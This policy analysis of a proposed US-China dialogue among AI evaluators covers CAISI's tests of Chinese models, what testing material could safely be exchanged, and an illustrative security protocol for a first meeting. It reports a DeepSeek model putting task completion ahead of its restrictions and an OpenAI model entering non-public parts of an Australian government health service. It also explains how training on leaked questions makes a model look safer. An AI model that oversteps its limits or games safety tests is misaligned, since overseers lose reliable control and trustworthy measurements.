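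China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when Bessent met Chinese officials just before the leaders' summit, he focused on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to set up the channel and hold another round of the dialogue in November.

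Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) referred to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, while the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology.

In a November speech, Bessent added model testing and human control of models to the expected agenda. China's public summary of the agreement had listed neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington may therefore want an exchange of testing practices that Beijing has not yet accepted, at least in public.

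Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule over the objections of two Chinese ministries. Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

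Bessent also said that day that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He evidently sees no conflict between exchanging test methods and staying ahead, but whether there is one depends on which methods the evaluators exchange.

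As of early December, there was no public sign that evaluators from the two countries had met under the dialogue. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who would be in the room?

The two governments have not said who attends the dialogue, which agency leads each side, whether CAISI takes part, or who would staff the incident channel.

Bessent has spoken for the American side, and the Chinese commerce ministry placed the first round under the trade talks. Trade officials can arrange a meeting of evaluators, but they can't explain how to design a test. CAISI would be the natural choice to do that. According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, when the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present role, it made the center the American representative in international discussions of AI governance and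 told it to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

However, CAISI's position in the government is changing. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. By 20 November, Trump had replaced Cairncross and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

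The Treasury might therefore arrange the meeting, the man who wrote the memo on Chinese theft supervise the American evaluators, and the head of US intelligence coordinate the policy behind the meeting. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that such a delegation had come to collect information. American counterintelligence officers would suspect the Chinese delegation of the same.

### CAISI and its tests of Chinese models

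NIST describes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI, as the U.S. government's main contact for companies that want their AI systems tested. In 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its annual budget is $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

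CAISI already tests Chinese models without China's help. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model yet and about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

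CAISI has also published preliminary results for another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. In an earlier test of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how closely the model's answers followed Communist Party talking points, and the figure was about 26% in one comparison. Chinese evaluators would probably find the talking-points test the hardest to discuss politely.

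According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), CAISI's work includes tracking the AI competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. CAISI's staff would know a lot about Chinese models, but their Chinese counterparts would know that anything they said could end up in an assessment of China's progress.

### Who evaluates AI in China?

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. Delo reported that several agencies share oversight, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission. The Cyberspace Administration and the planning commission have sent representatives to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Some agencies lack the technical skill to assess such models. Many of the best experts work at private institutes, which cannot force companies to let them test models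 or read the companies' internal records.

The likely counterparts fall into four groups:

- **Government agencies** can order companies to do things. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the authorities had begun to build a benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).
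- **State research institutes** have more technical staff. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory both test models.
- **AI companies** know their own models best but seldom publish what they find. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by the day of launch. The companies may have run other tests in private.
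- **Independent evaluators** publish more willingly. The safety company Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found it much safer than earlier versions. It also found cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*.

A delegation from only one of these groups could disappoint the Americans. An official from the Cyberspace Administration could promise that companies would report incidents, but might not know how a particular test was run. A Fangcun scientist could explain the test but could not commit a company or the state to anything. Most of the unpublished results belong to the companies, which compete with the American developers that CAISI works with.

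### Seven kinds of evaluation material

The information evaluators could share ranges from harmless to plainly unacceptable. The export column in the table is based on the rules for when a conversation counts as an export.

| Material | What China could gain | What the United States could gain | Likely export status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary and incident definitions | A hint of which incidents worry Washington | Fewer false alarms; an idea of what Beijing would report | Outside the rules once published |
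| Statistical and reporting methods | More reliable tests of its own models | Chinese results that Americans can interpret | Outside the rules if published or from research meant for publication |
| Public benchmarks | Almost nothing new | Scores that both sides can compare | Outside the rules |
| Capability elicitation methods | Ways to get more out of a model, including in hacking | Better estimates of what Chinese models can do | Outside the rules if published; unpublished methods for hacking or weapons work may need a licence |
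| Unpublished test questions in cyber, biology and chemistry | Questions to train on; a list of what worries American experts; sometimes a dangerous detail | Questions that Americans had not thought of | Case by case; some may need a licence, and others may be classified |
| Results on named models | Which American models are worth stealing and where their safeguards fail | Results that Chinese companies have not published | A score alone probably needs no licence; a log of an attack may |
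| Weights or internal systems | The model itself, or a way into it | A look inside Chinese models that are not public | Probably no control specific to weights, but BIS can require a licence because of the recipient or use |

Much of the first three rows is already public. AISI and CAISI belong to a ten-member network, mostly of national institutes, that completed its first guide to good evaluation practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member, but its evaluators can download the guide. NIST has published work on the statistics of model tests (NIST), and CAISI has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation (NIST). At a first meeting, the evaluators could go through these documents and discuss where Chinese practice differs.

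### When is it an incident?

Public documents leave a gap in the first row because the two governments have no common test for when to alert each other. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different tests. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks.

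During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's test would have required an alert, but Chan's probably would not have. Under Sisson's division the incident was an accident, but officials in Beijing who saw only the intrusion might have taken it for an attack.

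American and Chinese evaluators could work through ten such cases in an afternoon and compare their answers without revealing technical secrets. The exercise would still be of limited use, because governments can only tell each other about incidents they know of. According to Delo, no federal law requires American developers to report incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

### One model, two scores

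Without an agreement on statistical methods, the two sides could misread each other's results. Suppose Lin, the statistician from Beijing, and an American evaluator test the same public model on the same hacking task, and the model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Lin measures how often a single attempt succeeds and reports 5%. The American gives the model ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works.

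If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that is about 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. Both evaluators are right, but the American's figure is a better measure of the danger if an attacker can retry freely.

The two sides could compare their results if each reported the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the margin of error. This would help China test its own models, but Americans would benefit too, since people everywhere can download many of those models.

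### Capability elicitation

Capability elicitation is harder to share safely. A model that fails a task when simply asked to do it may succeed if an evaluator writes better instructions, gives it a command line, lets it check its own work, or trains it a little further on similar tasks. Evaluators may also switch off the safeguards. CAISI did this with the closed American models it compared with Kimi K3, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

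Work that reveals a dangerous ability in a model can also produce it. A program that raises a model's success rate at a computer break-in from 10% to 40% by guiding it through each step would do the same for an intelligence service that had the model. Evaluators could reasonably share general advice, such as trying several sets of instructions and reporting the best result, because most competent teams already follow it, but the program itself is much more valuable.

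The United States could gain a more accurate estimate of Chinese models' abilities. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek lagged by eight months depends on how well CAISI's staff could get the model to perform. If Chinese evaluators know how to get better results from it, the true gap is smaller. But the Chinese side has little reason to correct the estimate, since a rival that underestimates Chinese models might relax.

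### Unpublished test questions

Unpublished test questions lose their value if they leak to developers. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks for DeepSeek used material that CAISI considered uncontaminated, meaning developers could not have trained on it. One was PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built.

Suppose a private test has 200 questions about making a dangerous substance, and a model can answer 60 of them, or 30%. Its developer then obtains 50 questions of average difficulty. If the developer trains the model on the answers, it gets those 50 right and about 45 of the other 150, so its score rises to 47.5%. If the developer instead trains it to refuse those 50, its score falls to 22.5%. The second kind of cheating is more worrying in a safety test because it makes the model look safer without removing any of its knowledge.

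In biology and chemistry, the test questions themselves can be a risk. Experts write them about the steps they think are hardest, and a marking guide may explain which mistakes would ruin an attempt. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would find the questions and guide more useful than the score.

The Americans might receive good questions in return, since Chinese experts may worry about different methods. But the Americans could not rule out that Chinese developers had already trained models on those questions. After the swap, neither side could rely on its own questions any longer.

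Evaluators don't need to exchange anything to test public models. CAISI can download a Chinese model and run its private questions on its own computers, where no Chinese company sees them. Chinese evaluators can't download the leading closed American models. At best, they could test them through the companies' own services, with the safeguards on, and the companies could record every question. China would therefore gain more from direct cooperation on testing, so it may ask for more.

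### Results on named models

An evaluation result describes a particular company's product, and that company may not want a rival government to have it. CAISI can publish what it likes about a Chinese model it has downloaded. But it depends on American developers' cooperation to test their models before release, and they would be less likely to cooperate if they thought the results might reach Beijing.

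Even a success rate can help an adversary. If CAISI told Lin that one unreleased American model had built working attacks in 60% of trials and another in 10%, Chinese intelligence would learn which one to steal. A log of those attacks would help it even more.

Discussing results that each side has already published would be safer. The Americans could ask Fangcun's scientists how they decided that DeepSeek's model had ignored a restriction, and the Chinese could ask how CAISI arrived at eight months. The answers would help each side judge the other's published work.

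### Does evaluation knowledge speed up capability work?

Opponents of sharing can argue that evaluation and development use much the same techniques. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts automatically, and adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. A large collection of test tasks with automatic scoring is therefore nearly ready to use for training. Good tests also show a developer which weaknesses to work on next.

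Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, describes a similar overlap. Models trained this way can find strategies their developers did not expect. He says people usually regard that as progress in a setting with clear rules, but in the real world the same strategies may cross limits that humans have set. A detailed record of a model getting around a restriction could therefore help one team prevent the behaviour and another encourage it.

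Those who favour sharing can reply that Chinese developers already have skilled staff and plenty of public benchmarks, and that a lack of chips holds them back more than a lack of tests. Bessent himself said that China was probably many years behind in chips. DeepSeek came within months of the American frontier without any official exchange of test methods. Safer Chinese models would also benefit Americans, who can use them or be attacked with them.

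Each argument is right about some of the material. Knowing how to calculate a margin of error does not help developers make a model more capable. Training a model on 50 questions can spoil a test that includes them, but it teaches the model little in general. Thousands of varied, automatically scored tasks could improve a model, and so could good software for guiding it through long tasks.

Training to the test is the stronger worry, because it takes only a few leaked questions and can mislead the people who rely on the score. It is harder to say how much evaluation knowledge speeds up development, because that depends on what Chinese laboratories still lack. A sensible rule would be to discuss how to design and report a test but withhold anything a developer could feed directly into training.

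### Liu Chong's proposal

The last row of the table may be the easiest to settle. Liu Chong works at a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. He has argued that the two countries can cooperate without sharing model parameters (essentially the weights). On the American side, Chan has similarly suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that do not reveal sensitive details.

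If Beijing takes the same view, the two sides can leave out the material the United States would be least willing to share. Liu's affiliation may make the proposal more useful, since it suggests that people close to China's security services can accept talks on those terms. But the proposal is not an official offer, and China would give up little under it, because the United States would have refused to hand over weights anyway and some of China's best models are already public.

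The proposal also leaves a practical problem for joint testing. In 1988, each country could bring its own instruments to the other's test site. But if Chinese evaluators want to test an American model without receiving its weights, the American company has to run the model for them and can read their questions. CAISI would have the same problem testing a closed Chinese model. A first meeting limited to definitions, statistics and published results would expose neither side's models or tests, and would still give each side a better idea of what the other's scores mean.

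## Could a protocol make such a meeting acceptable to US security agencies?

A meeting about definitions, statistics and published results would involve little that American evaluators need to keep secret. Security agencies would still want to know who was attending, what the Americans might accidentally disclose, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. The protocol below illustrates how organisers might satisfy the agencies. No agency has proposed or endorsed it, and existing rules require only some of its steps.

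### An illustrative meeting

Eight American and eight Chinese evaluators meet at NIST in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on 15 and 16 June 2027. Each side brings one interpreter, and the organisers check the interpreters as carefully as the delegates because interpreters hear everything.

The Americans plan as if everything they say will reach the Ministry of State Security. This may be unfair to Lin, the Beijing statistician, but it saves the organisers from guessing which of her colleagues will report to an intelligence officer. They leave out any subject that would do harm if the ministry heard about it. That leaves enough for four half-day sessions:

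1. Both sides work through ten invented AI incidents and say when they would alert the other government.
2. They compare ways of reporting a success rate, including the number of attempts and the margin of error.
3. Each side analyses the same file of made-up test scores, to see whether they reach the same result.
4. Each side answers questions about evaluations it has already published.

Capability elicitation software, private test questions, unpublished results and model weights are off the agenda. So is the score at which a model would start to worry the US government. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for deciding when a model's hacking ability calls for special attention, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). An American who named the threshold could be disclosing classified information.

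The organisers therefore choose Americans who have never worked on that benchmark, since people can't let slip what they don't know. They also prefer evaluators whose names and jobs are already public. The government's best hacking specialists probably work on the classified tests, so these criteria would exclude them. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, so the nuclear specialists who did that work would also be a poor choice for a first meeting.

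### The schedule

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Do existing rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 17 March (90 days before) | The delegations exchange names, CVs and a draft agenda. An American official writes down what the United States hopes to learn. | No |
| Thu 1 April (75 days) | Checks begin on the eight Chinese delegates and their interpreter, who also apply for visas. | Commerce's access rules and visa law require screening, but not this early |
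| Fri 16 April (60 days) | Both sides fix the agenda and close their lists of names. | No |
| Fri 30 April (46 days) | American speakers hand in slides, with a source for every figure. | No, though NIST reviews talks that its staff give abroad or by video |
| Fri 14 May (32 days) | An export specialist signs a determination covering the slides. Speakers remove anything still in doubt. | Export law forbids an unlicensed release but does not require the signature |
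| Wed 26 May (20 days) | After hearing from the FBI and the State Department, one official accepts or refuses each visitor. NIST publishes the slides. | Approval yes, the rest no |
| Tue 1 June (14 days) | The delegations exchange their main questions. Reviewers have already checked the American ones. | No |
| Tue 8 June (7 days) | Counterintelligence officers brief all the Americans, who then rehearse. | No |
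| Mon 14 June (1 day) | Technicians prepare the room, a guest network and one computer for all the slides. The Americans collect clean laptops. | No |
| 15–16 June | The meeting takes place. | Export law applies throughout |
| Thu 17 June (1 day after) | Officers debrief each American separately. Technicians inspect and wipe the laptops. | No |
| Thu 1 July (15 days after) | Officers finish comparing the accounts and ask follow-up questions. | No, but NIST must refer suspected threats to the FBI as they arise |
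| Fri 16 July (30 days after) | The organisers submit a report, including every question that went beyond the agenda. | No |

The 75 days allowed for checks are a month more than the 45 the Energy Department recommends for its own checks. If the checks are incomplete on 26 May, the organisers postpone the meeting, because an exception for one delegate would make later exceptions hard to refuse.

Exchanging names early also lets the organisers check that the delegates suit the meeting's purpose. The two governments' first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Asia Society, however, blames the channel's collapse on both governments' reliance on generalists.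 In either case, the organisers could have seen the problem in a list of names and CVs. Under the illustrative protocol, the Americans cancel if fewer than six of the eight visitors have done evaluation work.

The rehearsal is an easy way to test the preparations. A colleague who has read only the published slides plays Lin and spends an hour trying to get the speakers to reveal something that isn't in the slides. If she succeeds, the reviewers narrow the talk or replace the speaker.

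During the sessions, an American scientist who isn't presenting has written authority to stop a colleague. Two Americans join every side conversation, including at lunch. The visitors may keep their phones and take notes, since nothing in the room is secret. Afterwards, the delegations write to each other through an office address, so no one has to give out a personal one.

### The same meeting in four places

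| Setting | Rules that apply | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory | The statutory bar and its waiver, the Energy Department's access order, export law, visa law | Visitors learn about a sensitive site and the people who work there |
| NIST | Commerce's access rules, export law, visa law | Visitors meet staff informally and see part of the campus |
| Third country | Export law and the Americans' own travel rules | Others control the hotel, the network and the border, and no access rule requires checks on the Chinese delegates |
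| Video link | Export law, NIST's review of calls, and the Energy Department's access order if its staff discuss unpublished work | The other side can record the call, and people off camera can listen |

The weapons laboratory is the worst choice of venue. The Energy Secretary would need to certify nine waivers to Congress by 16 May, one for each delegate and one for the interpreter. If a delegate fell ill after that, nobody could replace her. Nothing on the agenda requires a weapons laboratory, so the extra work would bring no benefit.

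Legal protections are weakest when the meeting is in a third country, where the Americans also have the least control of their surroundings. The organisers could arrange the same name checks voluntarily, but they would have to find an agency willing to run them.

A video link removes the dinners and coffee breaks where a collector can work on one person at a time. It also lets a reviewer message a speaker privately before the speaker answers a question, which a meeting room does not. The scripted parts of the agenda would work nearly as well by video.

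People don't get to know each other well on a call. Asia Society wrote in June that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, so the eight Americans might never have met their counterparts. If the incident channel ever carries an alarming message, it would help if the recipient knew the sender. Triolo, the technology consultant, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff.

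On security grounds alone, the video link is the best of the four options for a first meeting. NIST is the better choice if the governments also want to build working relationships, but it carries more risk. Officials may settle on a third country because neither side would be the guest.

The meeting could also be unofficial. Track 2 talks are between people outside government, while Track 1.5 talks also include officials who take part informally. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more scientists into both. University scientists know fewer government secrets, but they can't commit a government to anything, and they may not get a briefing.

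### China's government chooses the delegates

The objection that vetting cannot separate safe visitors from unsafe ones is stronger for an official delegation than for a scientist who applies to a laboratory on her own, because the state picks all eight delegates. If the senators who want a wider ban are right about Chinese law, even a delegate with a clean record must help the intelligence services when asked.

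The organisers can concede all of this, because the protocol does not depend on the visitors being trustworthy. It answers the objection by limiting the agenda to subjects that the ministry could hear about without harm.

The checks can still identify a known intelligence officer, or a supposed evaluator who has never published or worked on testing. Organisers can also use them to establish an institution's legal position. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, does safety work but has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2025. The Americans could discuss published research with one of its scientists, but they would have to take more care to stay within the exemption for such research than with Lin.

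### Harmless facts add up

One American might mention that testing a model takes two weeks, and another might say that the team can run two tests at once. A visitor who hears both can work out that the team can test at most about 52 models a year, and can start to guess which releases nobody tests.

Publishing the slides helps, because reviewers then have to consider what each figure adds to what is already in print. The protocol relies on the separate debriefings to catch remarks over lunch, and how well they do so depends on how the visitors behave. Suppose each American independently has a 30% chance of remembering the next day that someone asked about staffing. If the visitors ask all eight, the chance that at least one remembers is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, compared with 30% if they ask only one.

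A careful collector would ask only one person. No measure fully answers this objection, partly because debriefing works best against clumsy collection and partly because the reviewers don't know what information the other side already has. The organisers can limit how many new facts the other side learns, and a short agenda does that better than a long list of forbidden details.

### Experts talk beyond the agenda

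This objection has precedent. In the 1990s, American laboratory employees accidentally disclosed classified information in unclassified workshops, despite rules about what they could say.

Written questions, the rehearsal and the colleague with authority to interrupt make an accidental disclosure less likely. The choice of speakers limits the damage if one happens anyway, because an evaluator who has never seen the classified benchmark can't reveal its threshold at dinner. He could still reveal other sensitive information, such as an unpublished result for an American company's model. Organisers could reduce that risk by leaving out anyone who is testing an unreleased model at the time.

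This objection can be answered better than the others, by leaving out the Americans who know the most and from whom Chinese evaluators would learn the most. That makes the meeting less interesting.

### Meetings reveal people worth recruiting

By the end of the second day, the visitors will know which Americans are impressive, which are bored and which complain about their pay. Inviting people whose jobs are already public means the visitors learn few new names, and having Americans talk to them in pairs makes it harder to get one alone, but neither step stops the visitors from judging each person's temperament.

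The reporting schedule also ends too early, since the final report is due 30 days after the meeting and an approach might come two years later. The organisers could ask each participant every year about later contacts with the delegation, but a participant who has begun a friendship he would rather not discuss may not answer truthfully.

No measure removes this objection to meeting in person. It is a reason to prefer a video link and to weigh honestly the benefit of getting to know each other. The Americans will also form impressions of eight Chinese evaluators.

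### Hosting in China reverses the advantage

If NIST hosts the first meeting, Beijing can reasonably ask to host the second. Chinese weapons scientists made a similar request in 1994, and the Energy Department refused. At a second meeting in Shanghai, the Chinese hosts would control the room, the network, the hotel and the dinner guest list.

Clean laptops and briefings address part of the agencies' objection, but they don't give the Americans control of the building. Only the choice of venue can address the rest, so the delegations should agree on the location of any second meeting before the first. They could alternate between meeting by video and meeting in a third country.

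Refusing all visits also has a drawback, because evaluators might learn things in a Chinese laboratory that its staff would never include in a presentation. The Americans who visited China's nuclear test site learned a great deal from being there.

### One meeting creates pressure for more

Asia Society describes one form the pressure could take. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington tend to interpret this as a demand for American technology. A visitor could politely make this argument at the end of a successful meeting, and the Americans would have to refuse people they had come to like.

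The protocol can include some safeguards. Each approval covers one meeting, so a second meeting needs a new request, and reviewers compare its agenda with the first meeting's. The delegates can also agree to send requests for access to the diplomats, so that no scientist has to answer them.

None of this binds a president, and leaders who meet as often as Trump and Xi need things to announce. Whether to widen the talks is a political decision that no security measure can settle. Many advocates would say that widening the talks is the purpose.

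### What the agencies have published

Little has been published about the views of the agencies that matter most. In its advice on elicitation and travel, the FBI assumes that people will attend some meetings with foreigners and tells them how to behave there. This guidance is general and does not amount to approval of these talks. The FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates counterintelligence across the government, would probably give their view of a particular meeting in private.

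The Department of Energy states in its access order that it does much of its unclassified work with the international community and also has a duty to deny unauthorised access. The order allows broad approvals, which suggests that the department could accept an evaluators' meeting that both governments had formally agreed to, but the department has not specifically addressed such a meeting.

The Commerce Department gave CAISI its international role, but in June 2026 it also suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. That same month, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the government carried out the executive order, according to Asia Society. A meeting based on published results would be harder to arrange if the American side stopped publishing. These actions suggest that Commerce would want tight control over what CAISI's staff discuss,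 but not that it would refuse a meeting.

### What members of Congress want

Opinion in Congress does not divide neatly by party. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Semafor asked several senators about the planned dialogue. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's approach. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details.

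Several groups of legislators have since asked for more than the administration has offered:

- Twenty-nine House Democrats, in a letter released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats as *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), asked the Secretary of State and the Treasury Secretary for talks with Beijing. The lawmakers wanted the dialogue to be "focused and practical" and to reduce the risk of miscalculation, according to Anews' *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China* (2026).
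- Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues called for a formal agreement on guardrails and standards for developing, testing and using the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.
- Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley proposed a bill in September that would direct the administration to negotiate binding safeguards, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*.

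The Liccardo–Kiley bill is the closest thing in Congress to a protocol for evaluators. It would remove legal barriers to narrowly defined talks between American and Chinese AI safety experts. Participants could not share proprietary intellectual property, sensitive cybersecurity or national security information, or anything that would help with distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The State and Commerce departments would brief Congress every month, and CAISI would get $100 million, more than six times its current annual budget.

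It is unclear which barriers the sponsors have in mind, since the export rules already do not restrict published work. A law that clearly permitted such talks might still matter to a cautious government lawyer. But the bill's prohibitions are broader than they look. Evaluators discussing why a model failed a published hacking test could easily reach sensitive cybersecurity information within a few questions, so they would still need something like the illustrative agenda.

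The day after the Shenzhen summit, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China sharply criticized Chinese AI in a joint report. The committees' Republican chairmen found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they said Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American systems, and they urged the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems.

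These findings are about Chinese models in the American economy, and one can only infer from them that the chairmen would oppose an exchange of testing methods. Their evidence could support either side. Developers who extracted capabilities through fraudulent accounts did so by using the models, so a meeting without access to models gives them no new way to do it. The chairmen also warned that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, which is a reason for Americans to want to know how Chinese evaluators test them.

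### What former officials and advocates want

Chris McGuire worked on AI policy and chip controls in the Biden administration. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before a Trump–Xi summit, he predicted that China would not negotiate in good faith, but still recommended a narrow dialogue together with maximum pressure through export controls. He thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

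According to VOA, McGuire also told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, and that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. He would probably accept a narrow technical meeting, though he has not endorsed this design. His warning about concessions supports excluding trade officials and keeping chips off the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment likewise argued that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

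Paul Triolo is more ambitious about what the talks could cover. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that he has suggested a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and model theft. But he also calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive." He told VOA that whether the incident channel lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information, which is the best argument for a protocol from someone who favours the talks.

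MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, think both men expect too much. They propose that government specialists from the two sides meet regularly to share their existing practices, without negotiating. Each side would describe its testing protocols and its red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The first topics would include hacking, weapons and unreliable answers.

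Their format suits a security protocol well because neither delegation has anything to trade, so no one has a reason to offer more in exchange. Their list of topics is harder to accept. Red teaming for hacking or biological weapons amounts to capability elicitation and carries the same risk. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* makes a similar proposal for biological and chemical weapons, citing Soviet–American work on arms control verification. In the 1988 experiment, however, the two sides compared measurements of a quantity they had agreed to reveal, without teaching each other how to improve their weapons.

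Asia Society suggests that weapons risks may still be an easier subject than hacking, because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, while Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure make hacking especially sensitive. This is a fair guide to political will but not to what is safe to discuss, because a single detail about making a pathogen could do more harm than most details about breaking into computers. A first discussion of weapons risks could cover how each side decides who may see its test questions, without revealing the questions.

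### Who could approve or block the meeting

Nobody has published a procedure for approving a meeting like this, so what follows is an inference from the powers each body already has.

The White House would have to want the meeting. Bessent leads the talks and Jay Clayton coordinates AI policy, so either could probably stop it by objecting. Their departments and agencies don't all take the same position. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Treasury and State departments helped draft the chip restrictions that preceded the Shenzhen summit. The same two departments would handle much of the diplomacy.

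For a meeting at NIST, the Commerce Department would have to approve the visitors. The State Department could stop the meeting by refusing visas, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could require a licence for a demonstration. The Energy Department would have a say if it supplied the venue or any of the eight Americans.

The FBI has no formal veto over a visitor to NIST, but its records are used in the checks, and few Commerce officials would approve a visit after the FBI had warned against it in writing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and defends government networks, would have similar influence. Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a major role in assessing advanced models, but doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds of talks with China.

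Congress could not veto an individual meeting at NIST, but it could call the organisers to a hearing, attach conditions to NIST's budget or pass a ban. American AI companies also have an informal veto, because CAISI tests their unreleased models only with their consent. Beijing could decline to send anyone.

Many bodies can therefore block the meeting, and none is clearly responsible for it. Asia Society found the same problem across American policy on advanced AI, where the people with authority are not the ones who know how to test models. The illustrative protocol needs one official to sign it. The director of NIST would be a sensible choice, since he or she is senior enough to hear out the FBI and close enough to the science to judge the agenda.

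The political climate could matter more than the protocol. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe national security or company secrets had been compromised. Whether or not the accusations are true, an official who approves a meeting with Chinese scientists that winter will expect hostile questions.

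### Assurances that past approvals have required

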